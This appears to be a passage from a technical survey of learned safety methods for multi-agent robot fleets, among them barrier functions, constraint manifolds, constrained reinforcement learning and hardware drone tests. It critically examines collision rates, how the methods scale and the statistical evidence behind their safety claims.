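If a whole scene is rotated, the safe actions rotate with it and the danger stays the same. An ordinary network has to learn this from examples, but *Deep Equivariant Multi-Agent Control Barrier Functions* (Bousias, Lindemann and Pappas, 2025) builds the symmetry into the network. The network expresses each neighbourhood in the agent's own frame of reference before processing it, then rotates the resulting action back. The barrier value is therefore exactly the same for every rotated or shifted copy of a scene, so one training example covers all of them.

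For drones, the permitted changes are shifts in any direction and rotations about the vertical axis. They exclude tilting the scene, because gravity would then point the wrong way. They also exclude mirror images, which lets a policy follow a convention such as "always pass on the right" when an obstacle lies exactly ahead. A policy that treated mirror images alike could not choose a side in that case.

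Bousias and colleagues argue that it is enough to search for symmetric barrier functions, because averaging any valid barrier function over all rotations gives a symmetric one that is also valid. The argument seems to need a further condition, since a valid function guarantees a suitable action for each rotated scene separately, but the average is valid only if one action works for all the rotated scenes together.

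In simulations without obstacles, GCBF+ and its symmetric version kept every drone safe in groups of 8 and 16. With 64 drones in a cube of side 4, GCBF+ had a safety rate of 96.5% and an average of 0.23 collisions per drone, compared with 98.8% and 0.04 for the symmetric version. The gain comes from better use of the training data. The symmetries do little to simplify verification, because they remove only four of the 132 state variables that a drone with ten neighbours has in this model.

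### A fixed safety layer under a learned planner

In HMM, a system by Guo and colleagues, a graph network trained with MAPPO gives each agent a nearby target point every eight time steps. A controller with no learned parameters then steers the agent towards that point and enforces the constraints, so there is no learned barrier function to verify.

The controller adds a slack variable $\mu$ for each constraint. With the sign convention used so far, it requires

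$$c = \mu - h = 0, \qquad \mu \ge 0.$$

The states that satisfy this equation form the constraint manifold. An agent that stays on the manifold has $h = \mu \ge 0$ and is therefore safe. The slack changes at the rate $\alpha(\mu)\,u_\mu$, where $u_\mu$ is an artificial control and $\alpha(0) = 0$, so it slows down as it nears zero. For the two agents on the line, $\alpha(\mu) = \mu$ and $u_\mu \ge -1$ give $\dot h \ge -h$, and the speed limit is again 0.075. The manifold thus expresses the same idea as a barrier function, but computes the action differently:

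$$\begin{bmatrix} u \\ u_\mu \end{bmatrix} = -J^{\dagger}\psi \;-\; \lambda J^{\dagger}c \;+\; B\,u_{\text{ref}}.$$

Here $J$ describes how the agent's controls change $c$, $J^\dagger$ is the pseudoinverse of $J$, and $\psi$ is the change in $c$ that the agent does not control, including the effect of its neighbours' movements. The first term cancels that change, the second corrects numerical errors, and the third keeps the part of the desired action $u_{\text{ref}}$ that leaves $c$ unchanged. The formula gives the action directly, so the agent does not have to solve a quadratic program. In tests by Guo and colleagues, training took 9.4 hours, compared with an estimated 137 hours for a controller that solves one at every step.

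Guo and colleagues prove that, under "mild assumptions", agents that start on their manifolds stay safe forever. The measured results come close to this guarantee but do not match it. The table shows three of their six tasks. "Manifold only" combines the safety controller with a simple rule that steers agents toward the goal.

| Task | Safe, no safety layer | Safe, manifold only | Safe, full system | Success, no safety layer | Success, manifold only | Success, full system |
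|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spreading out over goals | 32.2% | 97.6% | 99.8% | 32.2% | 49.2% | 87.3% |
| Vehicles that steer like bicycles | 61.0% | 97.2% | 98.6% | 59.2% | 54.7% | 64.7% |
| Drones with simplified dynamics | 74.4% | 99.6% | 99.8% | 40.0% | 42.9% | 93.7% |

Across all six tasks, the full system kept between 98.6% and 99.9% of agents safe. Guo and colleagues trained it with three agents and report safety rates near 100% with up to 21 agents or obstacles. Still, at 98.6%, one or two agents in a group of 100 would be unsafe per episode.

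The violations don't contradict the theorem, because the simulations don't meet its assumptions. Guo and colleagues give four reasons. The proof assumes continuous time, but the simulator moves in steps. Each agent considers only its nearest few neighbours, so a neighbour that joins the list may already be too close. The agents estimate their neighbours' states from local observations, which are not exact. Finally, the theorem requires that an agent have at least as many controls as constraints it is only just meeting. An agent on a plane has two controls, so a robot hemmed in by three others breaks this condition, which is easy to meet in open space but not in a crowd.

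Another assumption looks problematic even in continuous time. The theorem lets each agent observe its neighbours' positions and velocities, but Guo and colleagues' safety distance includes a braking margin that depends on how fast two agents approach each other. Its rate of change therefore depends on both agents' accelerations, including the one the neighbour is choosing at the same moment. An agent that knows only positions and velocities cannot cancel this part of $\psi$ exactly.

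In the first task, the learned planner cut the share of unsafe agents from 2.4% to 0.17%. If the assumptions behind the controller's guarantee held, the choice of planner would not affect safety, because the controller would correct any target point. The learned planner probably helped by steering agents away from crowded situations where the guarantee no longer applies. Part of the measured safety therefore comes from a learned network that nobody has verified.

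## Simulation experiments with growing numbers of agents

Most scalable methods rely on trained networks whose safety has not been proven, so researchers run large groups of agents in a simulator and count the failures. The counts depend on what the researchers measure and on whether the space grows with the number of agents.

### What a safety rate means for a whole fleet

In their tests of GCBF+, Zhang and colleagues define the safety rate as the share of agents that never collide with another agent or an obstacle during a run. The reach rate is the share of agents that arrive at their goals by the end, and the success rate is the share that arrive without ever colliding.

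These rates are per agent, but an operator usually needs to know whether the whole fleet will avoid collisions. At a safety rate of 99%, about 10 of 1,024 agents collide in each run. If the agents failed independently, the chance that none collides would be 0.99¹⁰²⁴, or about 3 in 100,000.

| Agents | Average number that collide at a 99% safety rate | Chance of a run without collisions, if failures are independent |
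|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.08 | 92% |
| 32 | 0.32 | 72% |
| 256 | 2.6 | 8% |
| 1,024 | 10.2 | 0.003% |

Failures are not independent, because a collision between agents involves at least two of them. If every collision involved exactly two agents and collisions were otherwise unrelated, a 99% safety rate among 1,024 agents would mean about five collisions per run, and the chance of a run with none would be about 0.6%. At the other extreme, all the agents might collide in one run out of a hundred and none in the other 99. The safety rate would still be 99%, but 99% of runs would have no collisions. The safety rate alone is therefore a poor measure of how often the whole fleet stays safe.

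Zhang and colleagues ran each test 96 times, with 32 random arrangements for each of three trained policies. Each run lasted 4,096 time steps, which is about two minutes in most of the simulated environments. For 1,024 independent agents to have a 99% chance of a run without collisions, the safety rate would have to be about 99.999%, or about one colliding agent in all 96 runs. Even if none of the runs contained a collision, the true probability of one could still be as high as about 3% per run, at 95% confidence.

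### GCBF+ with up to 1,024 agents

The GCBF+ tests date from 2024 and are larger than most that followed. Zhang and colleagues trained the policy with eight agents and eight obstacles, then tested it on groups of 8 to 1,024 agents without obstacles. They simulated five kinds of agents, from points that can set their velocity directly to a detailed model of a small drone. For each kind, they kept the size of the test area fixed as the group grew. The table shows the effect on points that steer by accelerating in two dimensions.

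| Setting | Agents | Side of the square | Agents per unit of area |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training | 8 | 4 | 0.5 |
| Smallest test | 8 | 8 | 0.125 |
| Largest test | 1,024 | 8 | 16 |
| Largest test with obstacles | 1,024 | 32 | 1 |

The largest group in the fixed area was 128 times as dense as the smallest and 32 times as dense as the group in training. Evenly spaced neighbours would have been 0.25 apart at that density, only two and a half times the collision distance. The cars had a larger square and reached only a quarter of this maximum density.

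The comparison with 1,024 agents, the largest size, included only GCBF+, its predecessor and InforMARL, the graph-network algorithm by Nayak and colleagues. The central safety filter was tested with up to 32 agents because of its computing time. Decentralised filters and model predictive control were tested with up to 256, but only because one computer had to simulate every agent's calculations. In a real fleet each agent could carry its own processor, so the methods themselves are not limited to 256 agents.

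In model predictive control, each agent repeatedly plans several steps ahead. Here, each agent assumed that its neighbours would keep their current velocities. The success rate fell sharply as the groups grew, and safety was worst among agents that could change velocity instantly, since their movements are the hardest to predict.

InforMARL's reach rate stayed near 100% at every group size, but its safety rate dropped significantly as the space became more crowded. GCBF+ remained safer, although fewer of its agents reached their goals. Zhang and colleagues report a safety rate of over 80% for GCBF+ with more than 1,000 agents, so up to about 200 of 1,024 agents could still collide in a run.

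The differences were largest for agents with complicated dynamics. Zhang and colleagues report that GCBF+'s success rate was 44% higher than InforMARL's for cars and 45% higher for the detailed drone model. These seem to be percentage points, since relative percentages would not fit the figures they give for the predecessor. If so, InforMARL's success rate was at most about 56%. Since nearly all of its agents arrived, more than four in ten must have collided on the way.

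The simulator lets agents continue after a collision, so InforMARL's reach rate of nearly 100% includes agents that passed through others, which real drones cannot do. GCBF+'s reach rate has the same flaw, but it matters less where fewer agents collide. The success rate is a fairer measure because it excludes agents that collided, but it still does not account for wreckage that could block the remaining agents.

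### Does GCBF+ avoid a trade-off?

Zhang and colleagues' results only support their claim of no trade-off between safety and performance when agents have enough room. As more agents were added to the fixed area, the reach rate of GCBF+ declined faster than InforMARL's, probably because of deadlocks.

InforMARL rewards agents for reaching their goals, so they can learn to leave the direct route when others are in the way, which GCBF+ agents cannot. In a crowd, this helps more agents reach their goals but also leads to more collisions.

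The settings of GCBF+ also affect the trade-off between safety and efficiency. The constant $\alpha$ in the barrier condition limits how quickly agents may approach danger. In tests with accelerating points, $\alpha = 0.01$ reduced the reach rate and $\alpha = 100$ reduced the safety rate, but performance hardly changed between 0.1 and 10. InforMARL did well with a collision penalty weight between 1 and 10. Lower weights increased arrivals at the expense of safety, and higher weights made the agents too cautious to reach their goals. GCBF+ thus seems easier to tune, though the two parameters are not directly comparable.

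In tests with 1,024 agents and 128 obstacles in a square of side 32, over 98% of the agents arrived without a collision. The most crowded test had the same number of agents at sixteen times the density. This suggests that crowding causes most of the losses and that the number of agents matters much less. The comparison is imperfect, because the obstacle tests covered only two fairly simple kinds of agents, while the figure of over 80% seems to describe all five.

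Since 2025, DGPPO and HMM have added reinforcement learning to the barrier approach, and Du and colleagues' SS-MARL has replaced InforMARL's collision penalty with a cost limit.

### SS-MARL at constant density

Du and colleagues enlarged the space in proportion to the number of agents, so local conditions stayed about the same as the group grew. In their navigation task, $n$ agents and $n$ obstacles share a square with sides of length $4\sqrt{n/3}$, which gives 5.3 units of area per agent. Agents sense and communicate up to a distance of 1, and a randomly placed agent has on average at most about 0.6 others within that range.

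The cost limit was one expected collision per agent in an episode of 100 steps. Du and colleagues trained separate policies for three, six and nine agents and tested each 100 times. They describe a cost of 7.00 with nine agents as within the limit, so the costs they list appear to be group totals. The table divides these totals by the number of agents. "Success" means that every agent reached its goal, even if some collided.

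| Algorithm | Collisions per agent, 3 agents | 6 agents | 9 agents | Success, 3 agents | 6 agents | 9 agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SS-MARL, shared policy | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0.78 | 100% | 93% | 3% |
| SS-MARL, separate policies | 1.30 | 1.08 | 0.94 | 100% | 38% | 0% |
| InforMARL | 1.31 | 1.94 | 1.56 | 98% | 52% | 0% |
| MACPO, shared policy | 2.57 | 3.92 | 4.24 | 87% | 0% | 0% |
| MAPPO | 3.47 | 2.31 | 4.23 | 96% | 6% | 0% |

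Only SS-MARL with a shared policy met the limit at all three sizes, but its average cost per episode rose from about two with three agents to seven with nine. MACPO exceeded the limit at every size, although its idealised version provably keeps every policy within it.

A success rate that requires every agent to arrive becomes stricter as the group grows. If agents arrived independently, the 3% success rate with nine agents would mean that each arrived about 68% of the time, and the 93% rate with six would mean about 99%. The policy trained with nine agents was therefore worse per agent as well as for the whole group.

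Du and colleagues also tested the policy trained with three agents on groups of up to 96, without further training. They report a success rate above 90% and fewer than five collisions per agent, better than both InforMARL and TEM, an algorithm in which agents learn to pass messages. They doubled the episode length to 200 steps because the agents had further to travel. The rate allowed in training would permit two collisions per agent over that many steps, so a result below five doesn't show that the agents kept to the limit. Five collisions for each of 96 agents would add up to 480, or 240 if every collision counts for both agents involved, so a run can count as a success despite hundreds of collisions.

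A policy trained with three agents did well with 96, but one trained with nine almost never brought everyone to their goals. The longer episodes do not explain this difference. If starting points and goals are uniformly random, the average distance between them is about 3.6 in the square for nine agents and 11.8 in the square for 96, so the larger group has to cover more distance per step, even with twice the time. Perhaps training with nine agents was harder, and the neighbourhoods in the large group resembled those in the three-agent training. If so, training a small group and transferring its policy is more effective than training a larger one, at least when density stays the same.

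The cost limit lets a designer choose between safety and speed. In a test with two agents and two obstacles, Du and colleagues set the limit to one and then to six collisions per agent. In both cases, the average cost during training settled near the limit. With the looser limit, the agents learned faster and took shorter, riskier paths.

### TRIDENT with 4 to 32 drones

*TRIDENT*, a preprint from June 2026, describes drones that provide computing services to people on the ground. Each drone chooses a server, decides how much work to pass on and adjusts its flight. In this task, a violation means that a drone used too much energy or that the fleet covered too little of the area, so the violation counts do not include collisions.

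The table shows the average violations over five training runs for fleets of increasing size. MADAC is the algorithm by Li and Azizan.

| Algorithm | 4 drones | 8 drones | 16 drones | 32 drones | Reward per drone, 4 drones | Reward per drone, 32 drones |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TRIDENT | 1.4 | 2.7 | 5.9 | 12.4 | −1.17 | −1.42 |
| MACPO | 5.9 | 11.4 | 24.7 | 58.3 | −1.40 | −2.21 |
| MADAC | 6.3 | 12.1 | 26.4 | 61.7 | −1.37 | −2.05 |
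| MADDPG | 31 | 74 | 186 | 453 | −1.35 | −3.41 |

The unit of these totals is unclear. For four drones, TRIDENT's 1.4 is the sum of two percentages, 0.8% for energy and 0.6% for coverage. A sum of two percentages cannot exceed 200, yet MADDPG reaches 453 with 32 drones. The totals for larger fleets may add up percentages for individual drones. Comparisons between algorithms at the same fleet size still make sense, but the totals cannot be read as the probability that a fleet breaks a rule.

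TRIDENT had between a fifth and a quarter of MACPO's violations at every number of drones tested. Its violations grew roughly in proportion to $N^{1.05}$, where $N$ is the number of drones, and MACPO's figures for 4 and 32 drones imply about $N^{1.10}$. Since the growth rates were almost the same, TRIDENT's advantage comes mainly from having fewer violations even with the fewest drones. The paper calls TRIDENT's reward per drone essentially flat, but it was 21% worse with 32 drones than with 4, compared with 58% worse for MACPO.

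Unlike its competitors, TRIDENT also has the advantage of built-in equations for transmission delays and energy use. Without them, violations with four drones rose only from 1.4 to 1.8, but the reward dropped considerably. When the researchers replaced the Lyapunov constraint with an ordinary Lagrangian, violations rose to 8.3, more than with MACPO. The low number of violations thus seems to come mostly from the constraint and the higher reward partly from the equations.

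A separate test measured collisions among eight simulated vehicles at a road junction. TRIDENT and a shielded learner had no collisions during training, compared with 2.1 for MACPO and 8.3 for MADDPG. TRIDENT earned a reward of 47.8 and the shielded learner 39.8. A correct shield blocks every collision that its model accounts for, whereas TRIDENT's zero is an average over ten training runs. TRIDENT's theorem bounds the total amount by which expected costs exceed their limits over $K$ rounds to the order of $\sqrt{K}$, which still permits violations. The junction test always used eight vehicles, so it did not measure collisions in larger groups.

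### SafeDiSTL and harder tasks

A task can also become harder while the group stays the same size. In a test from *SafeDiSTL*, published in October 2026, three agents push a shared package to a goal past one, two or three obstacles. If the package touches an obstacle, it counts as a violation by the whole team. A learning algorithm that penalizes all three agents equally may discourage one that acted correctly.

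SafeDiSTL instead divides the blame according to each agent's influence. It records a cost $\Delta c_t$ only when a violation becomes worse than any earlier one in the episode. Agent $i$ then receives

$$\tilde c_{i,t} = N\,\Delta c_t\,\frac{z_{i,t}}{\sum_j z_{j,t}},$$

where $N$ is the number of agents and $z_{i,t}$ measures how strongly a small change in agent $i$'s action at step $t$ would have affected the worst violation of the episode. Suppose the package overlaps an obstacle by 2, 5 and then 3 centimetres. The costs are 2, 3 and 0, which add up to the deepest overlap. If the three agents' sensitivities at the second step are 6, 1 and 1, their costs are 6.75, 1.125 and 1.125, with an average of 3.

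The algorithm needs a differentiable simulation to calculate the sensitivities, or many extra simulations to estimate them. It also ignores the direction of an agent's influence, so an agent that pulled the package away from the obstacle can receive as much blame as one that pushed it closer.

The main measure is safe success, the share of episodes in which the package reaches the goal without touching an obstacle. The figures are averages over six training runs.

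| Obstacles | SafeDiSTL | MAPPO-Lagrangian | MAPPO | MACPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 35.6% | 7.0% | 8.8% | 0% |
| 2 | 16.2% | 4.5% | 2.5% | 0% |
| 3 | 3.5% | 2.2% | 1.0% | 0% |

Safe success fell by 90% with no added agents, so group size alone is a poor measure of difficulty. SafeDiSTL's advantage also shrank. It was far larger than the variation between training runs with one obstacle, but with three, the gap between 3.5% and 2.2% was small compared with standard deviations of 2.3 and 1.0 percentage points. MAPPO-Lagrangian also avoided contact slightly more often than SafeDiSTL with three obstacles, in 21% of episodes compared with 17%.

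SafeDiSTL did better on two other tasks. In the first, four agents had to pass through narrow openings while staying close enough to communicate. SafeDiSTL's safe success rate was 44%, compared with 4% for MACPO. In the second, a traffic task, agents controlled how many vehicles entered a shared central district. SafeDiSTL cut the time above the congestion limit to 0.3% of MAPPO's while keeping 71% of the completed trips. MACPO reduced congestion about as well but kept only 48% of the trips.

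### A claim of zero violations

In *Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Through Neural Graph Control Barrier Functions*, an extended abstract at the AAMAS conference, Deng, Li and colleagues (2026) claim that their method consistently achieves zero violations. They first train a MAPPO policy without explicit safety constraints and freeze it. They then train a graph network to add a correction to each action by imitating a safety filter.

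In the test, agents spread out to cover an equal number of landmarks. They must stay at least 0.18 apart and away from the edge of the area.

| Method | Violation rate | Arrival rate |
|---|---|---|
| MAPPO | 31.2% | 84.8% |
| MAPPO-Lagrangian | 8.4% | 80.9% |
| MAPPO with learned correction | 3.3% | 82.9% |
| MACPO | 2.3% | 72.7% |

The correction removed about nine-tenths of MAPPO's violations and lowered the arrival rate by only about two percentage points. This is a good result, although violations still occurred at a rate of 3.3%. MACPO's violation rate was lower still, but the difference is within the spread that Deng and colleagues report.

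The claim also has theoretical problems. As with GCBF+, a network that imitates a filter does not have the filter's guarantee. The method also cannot protect agents during the first stage of training, when the MAPPO policy learns without the correction. The definition of the violation rate is unclear too. Deng and colleagues define it as one minus the arrival rate, but that would give 17% for their method, so the table must use a different definition. They do not say how many agents took part, so the result does not show how the method scales.

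### Why the results are hard to compare

In each of these studies, the same researchers proposed the new method and ran the methods it was meant to beat. The outcome can depend heavily on the study, as MACPO's results show.

| Study and task | Safety measure | MACPO | New method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Du and colleagues, 6 agents | Collisions per agent | 3.9 | 0.69 |
| *TRIDENT*, 32 drones | Total violations | 58.3 | 12.4 |
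| *SafeDiSTL*, package and 1 obstacle | Episodes without contact | 9% | 82% |
| Deng and colleagues, landmarks | Violation rate | 2.3% | 3.3% |

MACPO looks unsafe in some of these tests and safest in another, perhaps partly because of the network it runs on. Du and colleagues gave SS-MARL a graph network but ran MACPO with an ordinary recurrent network that takes a fixed-size list of inputs, so their comparison mixes the effect of the safety method with that of the network. Deng and colleagues gave all methods the same type of network and the same training budget, and MACPO had the fewest violations. Since the tasks also differ, this is only a hint that the network matters.

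Penalties cause a similar problem for InforMARL. In the original algorithm, the penalty for each step in a collision equals the bonus for each step at the goal. Du and colleagues made the collision penalty half as large as the goal bonus and report that larger penalties stopped the algorithm from learning the task and did not make it safer. Zhang and colleagues weighted collisions 10 to 50 times as heavily as arrival, with different weights for different kinds of agents, and also penalised agents for departing from a simple controller's actions. Because the incentives differed so much, InforMARL's collision rates in the two studies are hard to compare.

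Most studies also use few training runs. Zhang and colleagues used three, the TRIDENT scaling test used five, and SafeDiSTL used six. Testing the same policy many times cannot show how often training produces a bad one. If one training run in five led to an unsafe policy, there would be about a one-in-two chance that three runs all produced safe policies, and about a one-in-four chance that six did. SafeDiSTL's results with two obstacles suggest that training runs can vary widely, with a standard deviation of 11 percentage points around an average of 16%.

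Researchers could separate the effects of number and density by testing a fixed number of agents in areas of different sizes, then repeating the test with other numbers. The GCBF+ experiments nearly do this, but they change the obstacles as well as the area. A useful test would also stop or disable agents that crash and report the share of runs without any collision.

All the agents in these experiments cooperate. In GCBF+, an agent's barrier condition holds only if its neighbours use the same policy as in training. In the same study, agents using model predictive control had to guess how their neighbours would move, and many collided. Collisions could also happen when a delivery drone meets another company's drone, because it has to make the same kind of guess.

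## Evidence from robots and working fleets

The hardware tests of GCBF+ and SS-MARL used at most eight robots at a time, although both methods ran with far larger groups in simulation. Because real robots fly through moving air and receive commands late, a few dozen flights can reveal errors in the motion model that thousands of simulated episodes would miss. That is still too few flights to measure a low collision rate.

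### The swap on real drones

Zhang and colleagues tested GCBF+ on Crazyflies, which are palm-sized quadcopters. The drones started in a circle, and each flew to the position of the drone opposite. The largest group had eight drones. Six drones made the swap 32 times without a collision, and they also succeeded in all eight runs with large fixed obstacles in the way.

Zhang and colleagues also ran two tests with moving objects, but do not report the number of runs. In one, a person moved a tripod-mounted drone unpredictably through the flight area, and the flying drones kept clear of it. In the other, four drones took off from small ground robots driving in a circle, and each landed on the robot opposite the one it had left.

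The drones did little of the computing. A tracking system with four base stations supplied their positions, and a laptop ran every drone's policy 50 times a second. The policy was trained on a simple model in which a drone accelerates exactly as commanded, so the laptop calculated where such a drone would be 50 milliseconds later, and the real drone's ordinary flight controller steered towards that point. The drones carried no laser sensors, so the laptop also simulated laser readings for them.

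Du and colleagues tested SS-MARL on miniature vehicles whose wheels let them move in any direction. They report no collisions in one navigation task with three vehicles and another with six, but do not say how many times they ran each task. A motion-capture system measured the vehicles' positions, and conventional controllers kept them on the paths produced by a simple motion model. The real paths closely matched the modelled ones, which supports the model for slow indoor driving.

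### Def-MARL

GCBF+ needs a nominal controller to steer towards the goal. *Solving Multi-Agent Safe Optimal Control with Distributed Epigraph Form MARL* (Zhang, So and colleagues, 2025) introduced Def-MARL, which instead learns the task from rewards and is designed to avoid all safety violations. The Lagrangian method is poorly suited to that aim because, with a cost limit of zero, every violation raises the multiplier and nothing lowers it, and large multipliers make training unstable.

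Def-MARL uses a budget $z$ for the task cost (the negative of the return) instead of a multiplier. Let $L(\pi)$ be the task cost of policy $\pi$, and let $W(\pi)$ be its worst constraint value at any time, which is positive if the group ever enters a forbidden state. The algorithm looks for the smallest budget that some policy can meet without a violation:

$$\min_z\; z \quad\text{subject to}\quad \min_\pi \max\{W(\pi),\; L(\pi)-z\} \le 0.$$

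In the drone swap, suppose the 10-second crossing ends in a collision and the 14-second detour does not. With a budget of 12 seconds, neither qualifies, because crossing makes $W$ positive and the detour exceeds the budget by 2 seconds. The detour qualifies once the budget reaches 14. A large $z$ does not enlarge the training steps as a large multiplier does, because $z$ is only subtracted.

The policy network receives the budget as an input and trains with many budgets. In flight, each drone searches for the smallest budget at which a second network predicts no violation. In theory, connected drones should then agree on the largest of their budgets, but Zhang and colleagues left this step out because it made little difference to performance.

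The safety guarantee holds only for perfectly trained networks, so the algorithm adds a margin to the predictions. In a simulated task with three agents, the safety rate was 93.4% without the margin and 100% with the largest one. The largest margin also raised the task cost by about a quarter.

In the first test on Crazyflies, three drones had to pass through a narrow corridor and cover three goals without being told which drone should take which goal. They succeeded from all 16 random starting arrangements. Seven drones, all that the team had, succeeded in all nine runs in the same space. In a second task, two drones had to keep a moving third drone in view without entering a zone around it, and they stayed safe in all 16 runs.

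The same drones did worse with model predictive control. When each drone planned for itself and assumed that the others would keep their current velocity, only 10 of 16 corridor runs succeeded, even though each drone had an assigned goal. The drones never touched in the corridor, where "unsafe" meant entering another drone's safety radius, which is wider than the drone. In the viewing task, 7 of 16 runs were safe. A central controller that planned for both drones was safe in all 16, which suggests that wrong guesses about the other drone's motion caused the violations.

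### How much a clean record proves

For each test with a known number of runs, the table gives the highest failure rate per run that is consistent with observing no failures, at 95% confidence.

| Test | Robots | Runs | Failures | Possible failure rate | Largest simulated group |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCBF+, swap | 6 | 32 | 0 | 9% | 1,024 |
| GCBF+, swap around obstacles | 6 | 8 | 0 | 31% | 1,024 |
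| Def-MARL, corridor | 3 | 16 | 0 | 17% | 512 |
| Def-MARL, corridor | 7 | 9 | 0 | 28% | 512 |
| Def-MARL, viewing task | 2 | 16 | 0 | 17% | 512 |

It would take about 300 runs without a failure to bring the highest plausible failure rate down to 1%. Even the 32 swaps cannot rule out a policy that would be unsafe in a large fleet. If each collision involves a separate pair of drones, a safety rate of 99% means about five collisions per run among 1,024 drones. At the same rate, six drones would complete 32 runs without a collision about 38% of the time.

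Def-MARL's simulations show the same effect of scale. With 512 agents at the density used in training, the safety rate was 99.5%, so two or three agents per run broke a constraint. At that rate, nine flights of seven drones each would probably show no violation. The hardware tests support the claim that policies trained in simulation can control real robots, but the evidence about hundreds of agents still comes from simulation.

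### What real robots add

The barrier proof for GCBF+ assumes continuous control, but a real drone acts on an old measurement and then follows each command until the next one arrives. If two drones fly towards each other, each at 1 metre per second, a total delay of 0.1 seconds lets them come 20 centimetres closer before either reacts.

Position errors reduce the margin further. If each position can be wrong by 2 centimetres, two drones may be 4 centimetres closer than the computer calculates. A laboratory tracking system keeps these errors small, but drones outdoors would have to find their neighbours with their own cameras or lasers, and an obstacle might hide a neighbour. The GCBF+ and SS-MARL tests did not include this difficulty.

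The barrier proof also assumes that a drone's motion depends only on its own state and action, but real rotors push air down onto any drone below, which affects its motion. The test flights included this effect only at the heights and distances where the drones happened to pass one another.

Messages between agents can also get lost. In the Crazyflie tests, one laptop had all the positions, so the policies did not depend on messages between drones, but a lost radio command could still leave a drone following an old instruction. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that Def-MARL does not account for noise, disturbances or communication delays.

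A designer can allow for bounded delays and errors by enlarging the safety distance, but then fewer drones fit in the same space. No safety distance is large enough for an unlimited delay, so a fleet also needs a rule for lost contact, such as landing or switching to one of the backup controllers used in run-time shields.

### A planner for crowds and a filter for pairs

Even with perfect sensors, the constraints imposed by several neighbours can conflict. *Resolving Conflicting Constraints in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Layered Safety* (Choi, Aloor and colleagues, 2025) divides the problem between two layers. A learned policy, based on InforMARL, plans routes that seldom bring several drones close together, and a separate filter handles imminent conflicts. The idea comes from aviation, where traffic planning keeps most aircraft well apart and an onboard system handles conflicts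 between pairs.

To decide which conflict to resolve first, the program uses reachability analysis to compute how far apart each pair can stay if both drones do their best to avoid each other:

$$V = \max_{\text{actions of both}}\; \min_{t \ge 0}\; d(t), \qquad B = V - r_s.$$

Here $d(t)$ is the distance between the two and $r_s$ is the safety distance. The filter gives priority to the neighbour with the lowest $B$. With the limits used for the Crazyflies, two drones can together brake at 1 metre per second squared. If a neighbour is 1.1 metres away and the two are closing at 1 metre per second along a line, they need 0.5 metres to stop and end up 0.6 metres apart. With a safety distance of 0.5 metres, $B$ is 0.1. A second neighbour flying alongside at a distance of 0.8 metres has a $B$ of 0.3, so the filter gives priority to the first neighbour, although the second is closer.

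The filter is a quadratic program like those used with barrier functions, but it includes only the most urgent pair's condition, which avoids contradictory constraints. Both drones in the pair are supposed to solve the same program, and each carries out its own part of the solution. This cooperation could fail if one of them has a more urgent conflict with a third drone.

The learned policy is meant to make such situations rare. Choi and colleagues compute a conflict range, 1 metre for the Crazyflies, beyond which a drone can avoid a neighbour whatever that neighbour does. They prove that a drone with at most one neighbour inside this range can avoid all its neighbours, provided that it can still avoid each one individually. The drone coordinates with the near neighbour while the others keep their distance. However, these other drones might conflict with one another, so the guarantee does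 not extend to the whole group.

During training, a drone loses reward if two or more neighbours are inside the conflict range and approaching. A single neighbour brings no penalty, so the policy is not trained to avoid every encounter. The filter stays off for the first half of training, and the safety distance grows gradually from zero, so the policy can learn the task before the restrictions tighten.

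Choi and colleagues flew three Crazyflies through two shared waypoints to separate landing places. The drones took 12.95 seconds under a policy trained with the filter and 25.29 seconds under one trained without it. Under the second policy, the filter held one drone away from the others, so it missed a waypoint and had to fly round again. The flights show a gain in speed, but they are weak evidence about safety because both policies flew with the filter. They also used a motion-capture system instead of onboard sensors.

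In simulations with eight drones, the layered method had no near-collisions in 25 episodes. DGPPO and a hand-designed barrier function had near-collisions in about 9% of the recorded data.

Air taxis were a harder test because they cannot stop in mid-air. In the first scenario, eight merged into one corridor, and in the second, sixteen flew along two crossing corridors. Choi and colleagues required a separation of 1,500 feet (457 metres), so two aircraft could be far apart and still count as a near-collision.

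| Training | Travel time, 8 merging | Near-collisions | Travel time, 16 crossing | Near-collisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No filter or penalty | 676 s | 0.055% | 987 s | 0.058% |
| Filter, no penalty | 618 s | 0.042% | 781 s | 0.129% |
| Filter and penalty | 451 s | 0.021% | 661 s | 0.056% |

The full method cut travel time by a third in both scenarios. It also more than halved near-collisions among the merging aircraft, but barely changed the number at the crossing. Without the penalty, training with the filter more than doubled near-collisions at the crossing, perhaps because the policy learned to rely on the filter in situations with several conflicts, where it offers no guarantee.

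### Warehouse robots

*DeepFleet* (Amazon Robotics, 2025) trains models on the positions, goals and interactions of hundreds of thousands of robots in Amazon warehouses. One model uses data from the neighbourhood of a single robot, and others represent the whole floor as an image or a graph. Amazon intends the models to support coordination and planning, but the paper evaluates their predictions.

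A model can predict traffic well without controlling any robot, so the number of robots in the data is not evidence that a learned policy keeps a fleet of that size safe. The abstract of *DeepFleet* gives no collision rates and does not describe the fixed rules or emergency stops that keep the robots apart, so it does not show how safe or unsafe the warehouses are.

### Driving policies trained against themselves

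The largest published figures for self-play driving come from simulation. In self-play, copies of one policy control the cars and learn by interacting with each other. *Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play* (Cusumano-Towner, Hafner and colleagues, 2025) describes a driving policy trained this way over 1.6 billion simulated kilometres. Its simulator, Gigaflow, produces 42 years of driving per hour on one eight-GPU computer. The policy learned without human driving data, yet outperformed earlier methods in recorded real-world scenarios. It also learned to avoid collisions, so the published incident rate does not measure the effect of a separate filter or emergency stop.

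Cusumano-Towner and colleagues report an average of 17.5 years of continuous simulated driving between incidents. At that rate, a thousand cars driving continuously would have an incident about every six days.

*Building reliable sim driving agents by scaling self-play* (2025) cites human crash rates of one police-reported crash per 800,000 kilometres in the United States and one crash per 24,800 kilometres in San Francisco. The rates differ by a factor of about 32, so they depend heavily on the choice of roads and probably on what counts as a crash. Neither is directly comparable with an incident rate from a simulator.

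A driving policy's safety also depends on the other cars in the simulator. In *Beyond Self-Play and Scale* (2026), policies trained by self-play with a simple reward almost never caused collisions with cars like themselves, but they were less reliable in traffic that followed a standard car-following formula, even after 100 billion training steps. The paper credits Gigaflow with an effective remedy, which is to vary the reward weights so that the simulated drivers behave differently from one another. Human drivers may differ in other ways, and *SPACeR* (2025) lists the gap between self-play policies and human behaviour among the main obstacles to using these policies on real roads.

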